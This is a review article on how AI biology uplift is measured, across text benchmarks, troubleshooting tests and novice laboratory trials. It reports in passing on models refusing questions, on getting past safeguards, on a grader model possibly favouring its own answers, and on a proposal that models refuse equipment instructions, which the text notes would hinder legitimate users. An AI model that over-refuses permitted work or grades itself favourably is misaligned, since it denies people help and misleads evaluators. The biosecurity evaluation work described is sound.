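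### Partial credit and passing in LifeSciBench

OpenAI applied rubrics on a much larger scale in June 2026. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) contains 750 tasks in general life-science research and does not focus on misuse. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks supplied 19,020 grading criteria, an average of 25 per task. Some tasks require an experimental design or a plan, and others an analysis or a critique. The model gives one answer to each task and cannot ask for clarification or correct itself.

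Liu and colleagues score answers in two ways. The normalized score is the share of the available points that an answer earns, and the pass rate is the share of answers that earn at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, averaged 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. Grok 4.3, the weakest of the five models tested, averaged 39.9% and passed 13.0%. GPT-Rosalind's average score was therefore 1.4 times Grok 4.3's, while its pass rate was 2.8 times as high.

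On 109 of the 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may give a plausible partial answer but miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete. An inexperienced user could easily mistake such an answer for a complete one. But some of these answers may have had no fatal flaw, since a model that reliably earned 65% on a task would never pass it, even if it left out only minor points.

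An answer can also pass while missing something important. In one published example, the model has to review a data analysis that contains three methodological errors. The criteria for one error are worth 18 of the 68 points, so an answer that missed it and got everything else right would score 74% and pass. The Long-Form Tasks autograder, by contrast, would have stopped at the first missing requirement. The question also lists the three parts of the analysis to examine, which spares the model much of the work of noticing that something is wrong.

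GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or links. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap matters for troubleshooting because someone whose experiment has failed usually has images and instrument readings to interpret. Liu and colleagues had independent experts regrade a sample of answers to check the automated grades, but the preprint gives no figures for how well the two agreed. OpenAI developed three of the five models it tested.

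### Hidden faults in GeneBench

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) gives an AI agent simulated data with hidden faults, such as measurement errors or an unrepresentative sample, and leaves the agent to find them itself. Its 103 problems also come from general science, mostly genetics, and do not test misuse. The prompt specifies the quantity to estimate but not the method. Each problem has between 3 and 13 decision points, where a plausible wrong choice leads to a materially different result. Unlike a model that writes a plan in one go, the agent can run analyses, look at the results and change course before it submits an answer.

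Grading is pass-fail and depends only on the final answer. GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. Li and Ho ran GPT-5.5 Pro under a separate set-up, and it passed 33.2% of the time. Problems with more decision points had lower pass rates.

Li and Ho read GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's accounts of their reasoning and found that in most failures the agent had noticed the relevant warning sign but had not changed its analysis accordingly. In one case, GPT-5.4 tried leaving out some distorting data and saw that the estimate changed, but kept the data in, while GPT-5.5 removed them. If this pattern is typical, evaluators who record only whether a model mentions a problem will overestimate its ability to recover from one. However, the finding comes from a manual review without published counts, and a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete.

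The pass rate alone would not have revealed this pattern. Li and Ho acknowledge that their grading treats an agent that gets six of seven decisions right the same as one that fails at the first. They suggest that future versions score each stage separately, which would show where an agent went wrong. The final answer would still show whether the error mattered.

### The case for testing plans

Text-based tests are cheap enough for evaluators to repeat on every new model. Li and Ho ran each of their problems an average of 29 times per model. They estimate that one attempt costs well under a dollar, while a human expert would need 10 to 40 hours. When evaluators test models on harmless stand-in tasks, no volunteers learn anything dangerous and nobody handles hazardous material. Repeated runs on identical tasks also make it easier to distinguish real differences between models from chance, which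 is often impossible in a trial with a few dozen people.

A poor result can also help rule out a weak model, because a model that cannot write a workable plan even with well-chosen papers is unlikely to lead a novice through the whole task. This inference depends on whether the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. RAND's exercise fell short of this because one of its two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams went back to searching the web. Their scores therefore reflected the model's refusals as well as its knowledge.

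Another limit is that these tests can rule out uplift only while models do badly. In 2024, the autograder already rated most of o1-preview's petunia plans feasible, and a test that most models pass cannot rule out uplift from any of them. Even a model that scores low may help someone who already has workable instructions and needs it only when a step fails. A test of first drafts would miss that kind of help.

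### What a written plan cannot show

On RAND's scale, a plan graded 3 needs substantial revisions and one graded 6 needs only minimal adjustment. The experts were thus judging how much someone would have to fix, but they had no way to judge whether the plan's writers would find and fix the flaws themselves. One team told the researchers that it had gotten the information it needed from its model, and then received the lowest score of the 12. The team never had to try any of its plan, so it had no failed steps to show that it was mistaken.

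The Long-Form Tasks rubric rewards plans that include checks and fallback options. But a novice can copy a good list of checks from a model and still misread a result, while an experienced researcher may write down very little and solve problems as they arise. Two people could submit identical plans and have very different chances of success, because much depends on how many of their own failures they notice, as in the five-step example.

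Pencharz and colleagues regard their tasks as useful proxies for human trials in which people submit text. But they consider it unclear whether the scores predict how much a model helps in a laboratory, where troubleshooting failed experiments is likely to be a major bottleneck. Experts who estimate a plan's chance of success face the same difficulty, since they have to guess how its writer would respond to setbacks.

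Among other changes, Pencharz and colleagues propose grading each sub-task separately, which would show how a model does on the steps after its first mistake. They also propose giving the critic the rubric, letting it point out one missing requirement at a time, and counting how many of these "nudges" the model needs to reach full marks. The count would measure how well a model uses a correct hint, but not how well it notices what is missing, because the critic would do that.

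They also suggest turning real troubleshooting conversations from human trials into follow-up questions with expert-written answers. In one of their examples, the user reports being stuck at a step because a material is missing, which tests only the choice of a remedy. In another, the user sends a photograph of a laboratory dish and asks whether it looks right, so the model has to decide whether anything has gone wrong.

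## Troubleshooting questions answered by models and by novices

A troubleshooting question describes a failed or doubtful experiment, and the respondent has to identify the cause or the next step. Graders of a written plan, by contrast, read it before anything has gone wrong. Evaluators can give the same troubleshooting questions to models, experts and novices and compare the three directly.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

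SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, created the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems they had met in the laboratory. The virologists each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The test leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

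In the usual format, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones. Grading is pass-fail, so one missing or extra statement makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has seven statements and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With 90% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 48%.

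Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Judging by the arithmetic, they may have assessed most individual statements correctly, even though they got most questions wrong. SecureBio matched the questions to each expert's specialties, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or language models. In SecureBio's own account, a virologist describes showing pictures of a failed experiment to several colleagues as the normal way to get help during a PhD. A laboratory group would probably have done better than its members did alone.

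The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and peer reviewers checked it without repeating the experiment. SecureBio concludes from the experts' low average score that individual experts often miss the consensus of their field, while models trained on text from the whole field are good at finding it. It also noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and the key could be wrong on those.

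Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

### What the question supplies

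An invented item in the same format shows how much of the troubleshooting is already done in the question. A student grows beans in two trays on a windowsill. After ten days, the seedlings in the first tray are short and green, and those in the second are tall, thin and pale. Both trays had the same seeds, soil and water, but a cardboard box stood between the second tray and the window. Which of these statements are correct?

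- The second tray got too little light.
- The second tray needs more fertiliser.
- Moving the box is a sensible next step.
- The taller seedlings had the better conditions.

The first and third are correct, and anyone who picks only the first scores zero.

Whoever wrote this question had already noticed that something was wrong. A beginner with only the second tray might take the beans' fast growth as a good sign and keep watering them. The writer also chose which facts to report. A real student may have other details to consider, such as a radiator under the windowsill, a new bag of soil or a missed weekend of watering, and one who doesn't know that light matters has no reason to mention the box. The list of statements then includes light as a possible cause, so even someone who had overlooked it will now consider it. An open-ended version would remove that last hint but keep the others.

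The exchange also ends with the answer, with no result to show whether the remedy worked. At home, the student would move the box, wait a week and look again, and if the seedlings were still pale, the first diagnosis would be in doubt. The item therefore tests only two of the four parts of recovery, finding a cause and choosing a remedy, and leaves out noticing the failure and trying again.

An image makes a question somewhat harder, because the test-taker has to interpret the evidence before explaining it. But an expert chose the image, so the test-taker can infer that it shows something relevant.

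### Planted errors in LABBench2

An evaluator can create the fault instead of relying on experts to agree about a cause. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 set of practical biology questions called LAB-Bench, takes this approach. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used 82 ProtocolQA questions to assess an open-source model, the question writers changed or removed a step in a published protocol. The model reads about a hypothetical bad outcome and chooses the correction from a list.

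*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks. Most of the researchers work at the company Edison Scientific, and others at FutureHouse and the Broad Institute. The troubleshooting part, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions based on longer and more complex protocols, some of them unpublished. For each question, experts introduced an error that would cause an unambiguous negative result, described that result, and asked what error could have produced it. The model must answer in its own words, and in some cases find the error in a PDF of the whole protocol.

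The instructions also tell the model to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once. A list of six possible causes may well include the right one, but someone in a lab has to spend time and materials testing each. A grader who accepted such lists would overestimate how much the answer helps a person who can make only a few attempts.

Planting the error gives a more certain answer key than consensus does, but it limits the kinds of failure the test can cover. The fault is always in the written instructions, where a careful reader can find it, so the test leaves out cases where a novice follows sound instructions badly. The test-taker also knows that a fault exists and that it was serious enough to ruin the result.

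Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench for the kinds of task that both sets cover. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic contexts. The range includes reading papers and searching databases as well as troubleshooting, so it does not show how much harder it is to diagnose a fault without a list of options. The models the team tested, such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

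### Real changes in BenchBench-Protocol

A third way to write questions is to look at what scientists changed when they used a protocol. Benchling, a company that sells software for recording laboratory work, compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on its platform, and built the 149 tasks of *BenchBench-Protocol* from the differences. At least two reviewers with PhDs and three years of experience as scientists checked each task. The model receives the published protocol and a question worded as a scientist might ask it, can search the internet, and gives one free-text answer.

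Only 29 of the tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. These describe a failed or odd outcome and ask for probable causes, and for a fix or a further check that would tell the causes apart. Giving credit for a good check is an advantage over the bean question, where the test-taker must commit to a cause, because with a real failure it is often wiser to find out more first. Another 38 tasks ask the model to audit a plan, and 35 ask it to interpret a result.

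A grader model gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, which are weighted by importance. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned an average of 59.2% of the available credit over ten attempts per task. The other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These are scores for sub-steps, and the benchmark sets no pass mark, so nobody can tell from them how many of Opus 5's answers would have rescued an experiment.

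Taking the best of each model's ten answers raises Opus 5 to 75.3%. It also puts Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% to 57.5%, although GPT-5.6 Sol leads slightly on single answers, 47.1% to 45.7%. Kimi K3's answers vary more, and some are very good, but a user would have to recognise the good ones to benefit.

The scores also depend on the grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra marked all the answers, although it was one of the models under test. When Benchling had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks, the average score rose by 5.7 points. Scores for Opus 5's own answers rose the most, by 10.6 points. That could be bias towards its own answers or a real difference in judgement, and 20 tasks are too few to tell. Opus 5 had the highest score under both graders.

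*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests to AI agents, describes a trade-off in this method, which stays close to real work but lacks a clean answer key. A scientist may change a step because it caused a failure, or because the laboratory had a different instrument or had run out of something. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's co-founder Singhal says his team had to learn to separate such idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning. He also says models fail by treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, or by missing small differences in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Benchling has a commercial interest in showing that models need more laboratory data, but these errors are of the same kind as the misread evidence in LabOPBench.

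No human experts took the test, so the result doesn't show whether a trained scientist would score above or below 59.2%. Benchling also chose difficult tasks, and models may do better on the routine adjustments that fill most of a working day.

### Novices with and without models

No one used the models' answers in any of these tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices such questions and let some of them use models. The participants worked on eight sets of tasks:

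| Task set | Content | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, including protocol errors | 28 | 1.5 hours |
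| World Class Biology | Advanced questions with short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The 13-hour limit applied to a single task, and most questions allowed an hour and a half. The ten non-scientists answered the first six sets of questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 participants did the last two sets, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. People in the model condition could compare answers from several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

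Accuracy in the trial rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models, a difference of about 12 percentage points, so participants with models still got most of the questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the trial's headline ratio of 4.16 a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 makes sense only as an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 takes 5% to about 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy by 4.16 would take it to 21%. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4.

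Results varied widely between sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a gain of 23 percentage points and a ratio of 5.4. On one ABC-Bench coding task, the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, a larger gain of 61 points but a smaller ratio of 4.7. On another coding task, both groups scored zero.

The all-or-nothing marking also enlarges the virology ratio. As an illustration, if every question had seven statements and people judged each independently, scores of 5.1% and 27.7% would correspond to judging about 65% and 83% of individual statements correctly, a ratio of less than 1.3. On the three sets where participants had to select all the correct statements, the researchers also counted how many changes would make each answer correct. People with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so the benefit does not depend on all-or-nothing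 marking, although its apparent size does.

The control arm scored low partly because of how SecureBio chose its questions. SecureBio had already removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and the control participants were non-experts searching the web. The control arm would probably have scored higher, making the ratio smaller, on a random sample of the problems that beginners meet in a laboratory, because some of those problems have well-documented fixes.

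Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts at most 30. The experts also worked without models, so the comparison does not show what a novice adds to a model or what an expert with a model could do.

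Model access showed no benefit on Long-Form Virology, the longest and most project-like task. The control group averaged 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task became one of interpreting a paper, because everyone received the key publication at the start. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. With one task and about 15 participants, the result is weak evidence against uplift on long work. The large gains on short questions are also weak evidence that models help with long work.

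### A record of best guesses

Every half hour, participants recorded their current best answer and their confidence in it, from 1 to 100. Most evaluations keep only the final answer, so readers cannot tell when the model helped or whether it later did harm. In this trial, the scores of participants with models rose over time on most task sets, while the control arm's scores hardly changed. On Long-Form Virology, the model group's scores fell slightly over time.

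Rising scores show that people with models improved their answers, which a single question to a model would not reveal. The scores don't show recovery from failure, because participants got no sign between guesses that they were wrong. Participants could also stop once they felt they were making no progress, so those still working at later checkpoints may have been more capable or persistent.

The confidence ratings are more informative about unnoticed failures. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%, compared with about 35% in the control arm. People with models were therefore better judges of their own answers, but they also reported near-total confidence much more often, and people who feel certain have little reason to run a check.

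Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to look for signs of error correction in participants' written comments. They estimated that access to models raised the share of responses in which someone fixed a major error by 37 percentage points, with an interval of 6 to 67 points. In the raw data, only 17% of participants with models and 10% of those without ever fixed a major error. When asked what help had been most useful, 35% of participants with models named explanations of concepts and 12% named error detection. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that models help people catch their own mistakes.

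### Why models alone often scored higher

On most of the sets with available data, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. The gap on the virology questions remains even if one counts only models that the novices could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled a third of their messages, scored about 10 points higher than they did, and o3 scored about 16 points higher, so participants would probably have done better by copying o3's answers.

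Some of the remaining gap comes from choosing the best model after the scores are known. A novice cannot tell in advance which model will do best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model's 41.1%. Refusals explain little of the gap, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

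Zhang and colleagues emphasize elicitation most, meaning how well participants drew out what the models could do. They found that 83% of participants with models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. One participant saw two models disagree about an option on a virology question and searched elsewhere to settle it. Such disagreement was one of the few warnings of an error that participants could get. But a person who knows no virology may change a correct answer after misunderstanding a web page they used to check it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

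That finding would be a poor guide to behaviour in a laboratory. Deferring to the model works on these tests because it receives the same complete description as the participant, who therefore has nothing to add. At a bench, the person sees things that the model doesn't, and the model's advice is limited by how well the person describes them.

On Humanity's Last Exam the order was reversed, with novices using models scoring 27.8% and the best model alone scoring 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers ended data collection early. With only 18 questions, two or three leaked answers could account for the whole difference.

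### Early warning and the problem of wording

The main argument for troubleshooting questions is that they give evidence early. Models outscored the median virologist on SecureBio's test in February 2024, well before anyone had run a large laboratory trial with novices. Evaluators can also easily repeat the questions on every new model, as they can with written plans. According to SecureBio, the questions target the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. A low score is informative too, because a model that cannot solve a problem an expert has described clearly is unlikely to solve it from a beginner's confused account.

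The expert average is now of little use as a threshold, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that its model did no better than other open-source models on the virology questions, yet scored about as well as the experts. If an unremarkable model can match the experts, an evaluator learns little from finding that the next one does too.

A more basic objection is that an expert's wording of a question contains much of the diagnosis. SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes considerable expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where expert-level help becomes useful. This answers part of the objection, because a person who is stuck knows that something is wrong and can learn the vocabulary to describe it. It doesn't address beginners who fail to notice a problem,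 such as the student who is pleased with tall, pale seedlings and so has no question to ask.

Zhang and colleagues' results strengthen the objection. Their novices with models could paste in the expert's wording, and 80.5% of them asked for a direct answer at some point, yet they still got nearly three-quarters of the virology questions wrong. Novices who had to describe their own failures would probably do worse. In Active Site's laboratory trial, where participants had to describe their own failures, the AI group completed the core tasks no more often than the control group.

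A real conversation has some advantages over a test question. A beginner can send photographs without knowing what they show, and a model can ask whether anything is between the tray and the window. *BenchBench-Protocol* acknowledges that its models might score higher if they could ask for clarification. But asking only helps if the beginner has started the conversation and the model's questions are relevant to the cause.

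The objection has much less force for trained people, who can write such questions themselves. SecureBio's scientists worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that it gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), although its limited judgement meant it still needed human input. Almost all the experts SecureBio asked after they took part in the virology test expected that a model that matched them on such questions would speed up their research considerably, though none was using one at the time. These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that a high score is a better warning about people with laboratory training than about the novices whom most company thresholds describe.

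Evaluators could measure how much the wording of a question affects a model's answer. They could show novices several runs of a harmless experiment, some successful and some failed, and ask them to write to a model only when they thought something was wrong. An expert would also write a message about each failed run, and the evaluators would compare the model's answers to the two messages. The share of failed runs that novices didn't write about would measure how often they missed a problem. For the other failed runs, the difference in the accuracy of the answers would measure how much the expert's description added. To test whether better answers lead to better experiments, evaluators would also have to let people act on the answers and report the results back to the model.

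## The Los Alamos pilot and other small laboratory studies

Wet-lab studies let people act on the advice they get and see the result. But Hong and colleagues point out that, apart from the Active Site trial, the public ones are very small, short or both. The best documented of these is the pilot Romero-Severson and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US.

### Design of the pilot

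Ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience took part. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, the researchers randomly assigned five of them to a control arm that had only the internet. The other five also had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and the researchers encouraged them to use Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI provided the access and technical advice.

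Over three days, each participant tried to get harmless laboratory bacteria to make a particular protein, using DNA that the researchers supplied. Each day had a pass-fail check, such as whether anything had grown overnight or whether a culture had reached a target density. An instrument then tested whether the final sample contained the protein. Anyone who failed during the three days could repeat the process once.

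### Skill-based uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted to measure skill-based uplift, an improvement in what an untrained person can do at the bench. Knowledge-based uplift is an improvement in how well someone can describe or plan the work. A model could provide a lot of knowledge-based uplift without making anyone better at handling equipment or judging whether a culture looks right.

The pilot scored physical results, so participants got no credit for a good explanation. Because both groups could also look up instructions online, the control group did not lack general knowledge about such a common procedure. But the checks cannot fully separate skill from knowledge. If someone's bacteria did not grow, the instructions may have been wrong or the person may have made a mistake in following them, and both count as a fail. Evaluators could separate skill from knowledge by giving everyone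 the same correct instructions. Any remaining benefit from the model would then have to come from help with carrying them out.

### Results and second attempts

The researchers published each participant's result for each day of each attempt, so readers can apply several scoring rules to the same ten people.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Model and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
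| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed the final confirmation as well | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On first attempts alone, the model group's success rate is three times the control group's. The ratio falls to 1.3 when second attempts count, and rises to 1.5 when success also requires the final confirmation. It is smallest, at 1.2, under sub-step scoring, which treats the three days and the confirmation as four stages and credits each person with the furthest stage they passed on either attempt. On that measure, the control group averages 65% and the model group 80%.

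The gap narrowed after the first attempt because more people in the control group had failed and could try again. Four of them made a second attempt, and two passed all three days. In the model group, two people made a second attempt, and one passed. Half of those who tried again therefore passed in each group, and the model group's advantage came entirely from failing less often on the first attempt. With so few people, this could easily be chance.

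Eight of the nine failures at daily checks came on the second day. All seven people who reached the third day passed that day's check, but two of them had samples that then failed the confirmation.

One of the two, a member of the model group, had passed all three days at the first attempt. The retry rule applied only to people who failed during those days, so this person never got a second attempt. The other had already used their second attempt. Under this rule, an unnoticed failure hurt a participant's result more than an obvious one.

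The rule also seems to have varied between participants. Two control participants have no first-day result for their second attempt, which suggests that they restarted from the second day with material they had already made. The other four repeated the first day. The inconsistency probably made little difference, since all four passed that day.

The scores show that some participants recovered from failures, but not how. The main sign of failure was a lack of growth after an overnight wait, which took little skill to notice. A participant who worked out the cause and fixed it would get the same score as one who repeated the steps and had better luck. If someone corrected a mistake before the day's check, the table would show only a pass.

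### What ten people can show

If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap in its favour as large as the one on first attempts about 26% of the time, and one as large as the gap in the final confirmed results 50% of the time. With five people in each group, the number who succeed would have to differ by at least four between the groups to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the model doubled the success rate from 40% to 80%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time.

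Two people in the pilot with no wet-lab experience completed the whole task using only the internet, so novices did not need a model to succeed. Even with access to a model, one person failed the second day twice. Both results are weak evidence about harder tasks or other people. Los Alamos employees may be better than most novices at following technical instructions, and o1 is now well behind the best models.

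Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather studies aim for detailed records of how a model changes people's behaviour, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, than for significance tests. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that uplift is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no answer to be useful. This is a good reason to collect more than pass rates, but studies still need a large control arm. Novices using the internet also get confused and make mistakes, and only a comparison can show whether a model makes this more or less common.

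They also propose an unusual rule of thumb for how many participants should have the model: one divided by the chance that the imagined attacker would give up after a failed attempt. A 1% chance means about 100 participants, and a group of five corresponds to a 20% chance. The rule has some appeal because an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would, if they kept failing, make about 100 attempts on average, the same number as 100 participants with one attempt each. But the two are not equivalent, because a single attacker might repeat the same mistake every time, or learn enough from the first few failures to succeed on the fourth attempt.

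### The Anthropic and AISI studies

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) briefly describes a 2024 wet-lab trial in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone, including the people without Claude, did surprisingly well on all the tasks. This left little room for Claude to improve performance, so the trial could hardly have detected uplift.

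Anthropic suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. That reading is reasonable for basic protocols but a weak guide to work in which most first attempts fail, because people who succeed straight away never have to diagnose anything. Anthropic also reports that in a separate trial, people with Claude 4 models wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with the internet alone. The difference between the two results might mean that models add more knowledge than skill, or it might arise because the laboratory trial used an older model and much easier tasks.

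The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published even less about its laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025, cited by Hong and colleagues as D'Cruz) states that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The report does not give the number of participants or the results of a control arm. AISI says it hopes to release more.

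AISI's study had no control arm, so nobody can tell how many of its novices would have succeeded without the model, as some people did at Los Alamos and in Anthropic's trial. The link between model use and success is also hard to interpret. Using the model more may have helped, but people who got further would also have had more to ask about, and the most motivated people may have both asked more and worked more carefully. In the much larger Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where they tested for it.

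### What observers saw

Romero-Severson and colleagues treat their direct observations of participants as a result as important as the scores. While developing the study, they tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT, which could take in video and sound as well as text, because they expected novices to benefit from richer instruction. The model repeatedly told people to press a red button on a piece of laboratory equipment that had none. This confused volunteers, and the researchers called it the "red-button problem". Switching to o1 with Deep Research reduced the problem.

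Some volunteers also found the multimodal model's voice annoying or said it interrupted them with too many questions. Others struggled to position the camera to show their work clearly. These difficulties have little to do with a model's knowledge of biology, and a troubleshooting question would not reveal them.

A large trial could miss such problems too. Hong and colleagues collected participants' chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks. In a chat log, an instruction to press a red button looks reasonable unless the user complains, but an observer standing by the machine can see immediately that it is wrong. An observer can also see someone skip a check, use the wrong tube or look at a dish without noticing a problem. People rarely write down such mistakes because they don't know they have made them.

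Small groups are good at revealing common problems. If a problem affects half of all users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five people will run into it, but if it affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 23%. Observing five people can therefore show that a problem exists, but it gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is or how often it ruins the work.

Close observation also has drawbacks. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers take notes independently, because one person may miss something or interpret it in a biased way. The observers need clear rules about when to step in for safety and how to avoid influencing the result, since even a small hint could rescue a failing attempt. The researchers thought it important to keep participants apart so that they would not copy each other, but they also recorded how participants interacted, so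 the separation was probably not complete. In a trial with more than a hundred people, evaluators could save labor by closely observing a random sample from each group and relying on logs for the rest.

Novices in the pilot seemed to struggle most when operating equipment with the model's help. As a safeguard, the researchers therefore suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biological equipment. This would also affect students and other legitimate users, and a determined person could look for a manual or a video instead. The pilot did not test whether such refusals would make anyone less likely to succeed.

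Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a study of this kind can take weeks to months, which is too slow to repeat for every new model. They propose running one or a few large studies to find exactly where models help, then recreating those situations in video, images and sound so that evaluators can test later models without repeating the study. AISI already uses similar multimodal troubleshooting questions, which combine a photograph with a question worded as a novice might ask it, for example about a reading on test equipment. In mid-2025, models scored higher than experts on these questions for the first time.

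All of AISI's questions start with someone asking for help, so they don't test whether a model can point out a mistake that the person has missed. Recordings of real novices could be used to test this, because they would include mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. An evaluator could show a model the video of an experiment and check whether it points out errors as they happen. The evaluator would have to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a novice who gets too many false alarms may ignore a real warning.

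## The Active Site trial of 153 novices

The Los Alamos pilot had too few participants to distinguish a model's effect from luck. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with fifteen times as many people in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. The participants were novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory without a teacher. The researchers recorded both partial progress and final results, so readers can apply several scoring rules to the same participants and compare the results.

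### Participants and tools

Hong and colleagues recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a control group. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read online forums, but they could not post questions or message anyone. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end.

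Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in, so the course did not favour either group. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the control group's devices and network. Four control participants later admitted to using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

### Five tasks, with two thresholds each

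The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. These three tasks together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. In the fifth task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find their own instructions and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

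Each task had a success threshold and a lower milestone threshold. In cell culture, success meant keeping the cells healthy through three consecutive rounds of growth, and the milestone was one round. In cloning, participants had to produce two DNA molecules that matched a reference, and one molecule with no more than ten errors was enough for the milestone. In virus production, success depended on the amount of virus, while the milestone required a fluorescent marker in more than a quarter of the cells. The RNA task required an estimate within a factor of two of the true value, and its milestone was a valid calibration curve.

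The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Two coordinators collected the samples under secret codes and mixed the groups before handing them over. Participants knew their own group, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind.

Participants could attempt each task as many times as they wanted, but they had limited time. The RNA task opened only at session 23, so they had at most 17 sessions for it. They could also work on several tasks in parallel, and repeating one left less time for the others.

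### Pass-fail results

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control arm achieved it.

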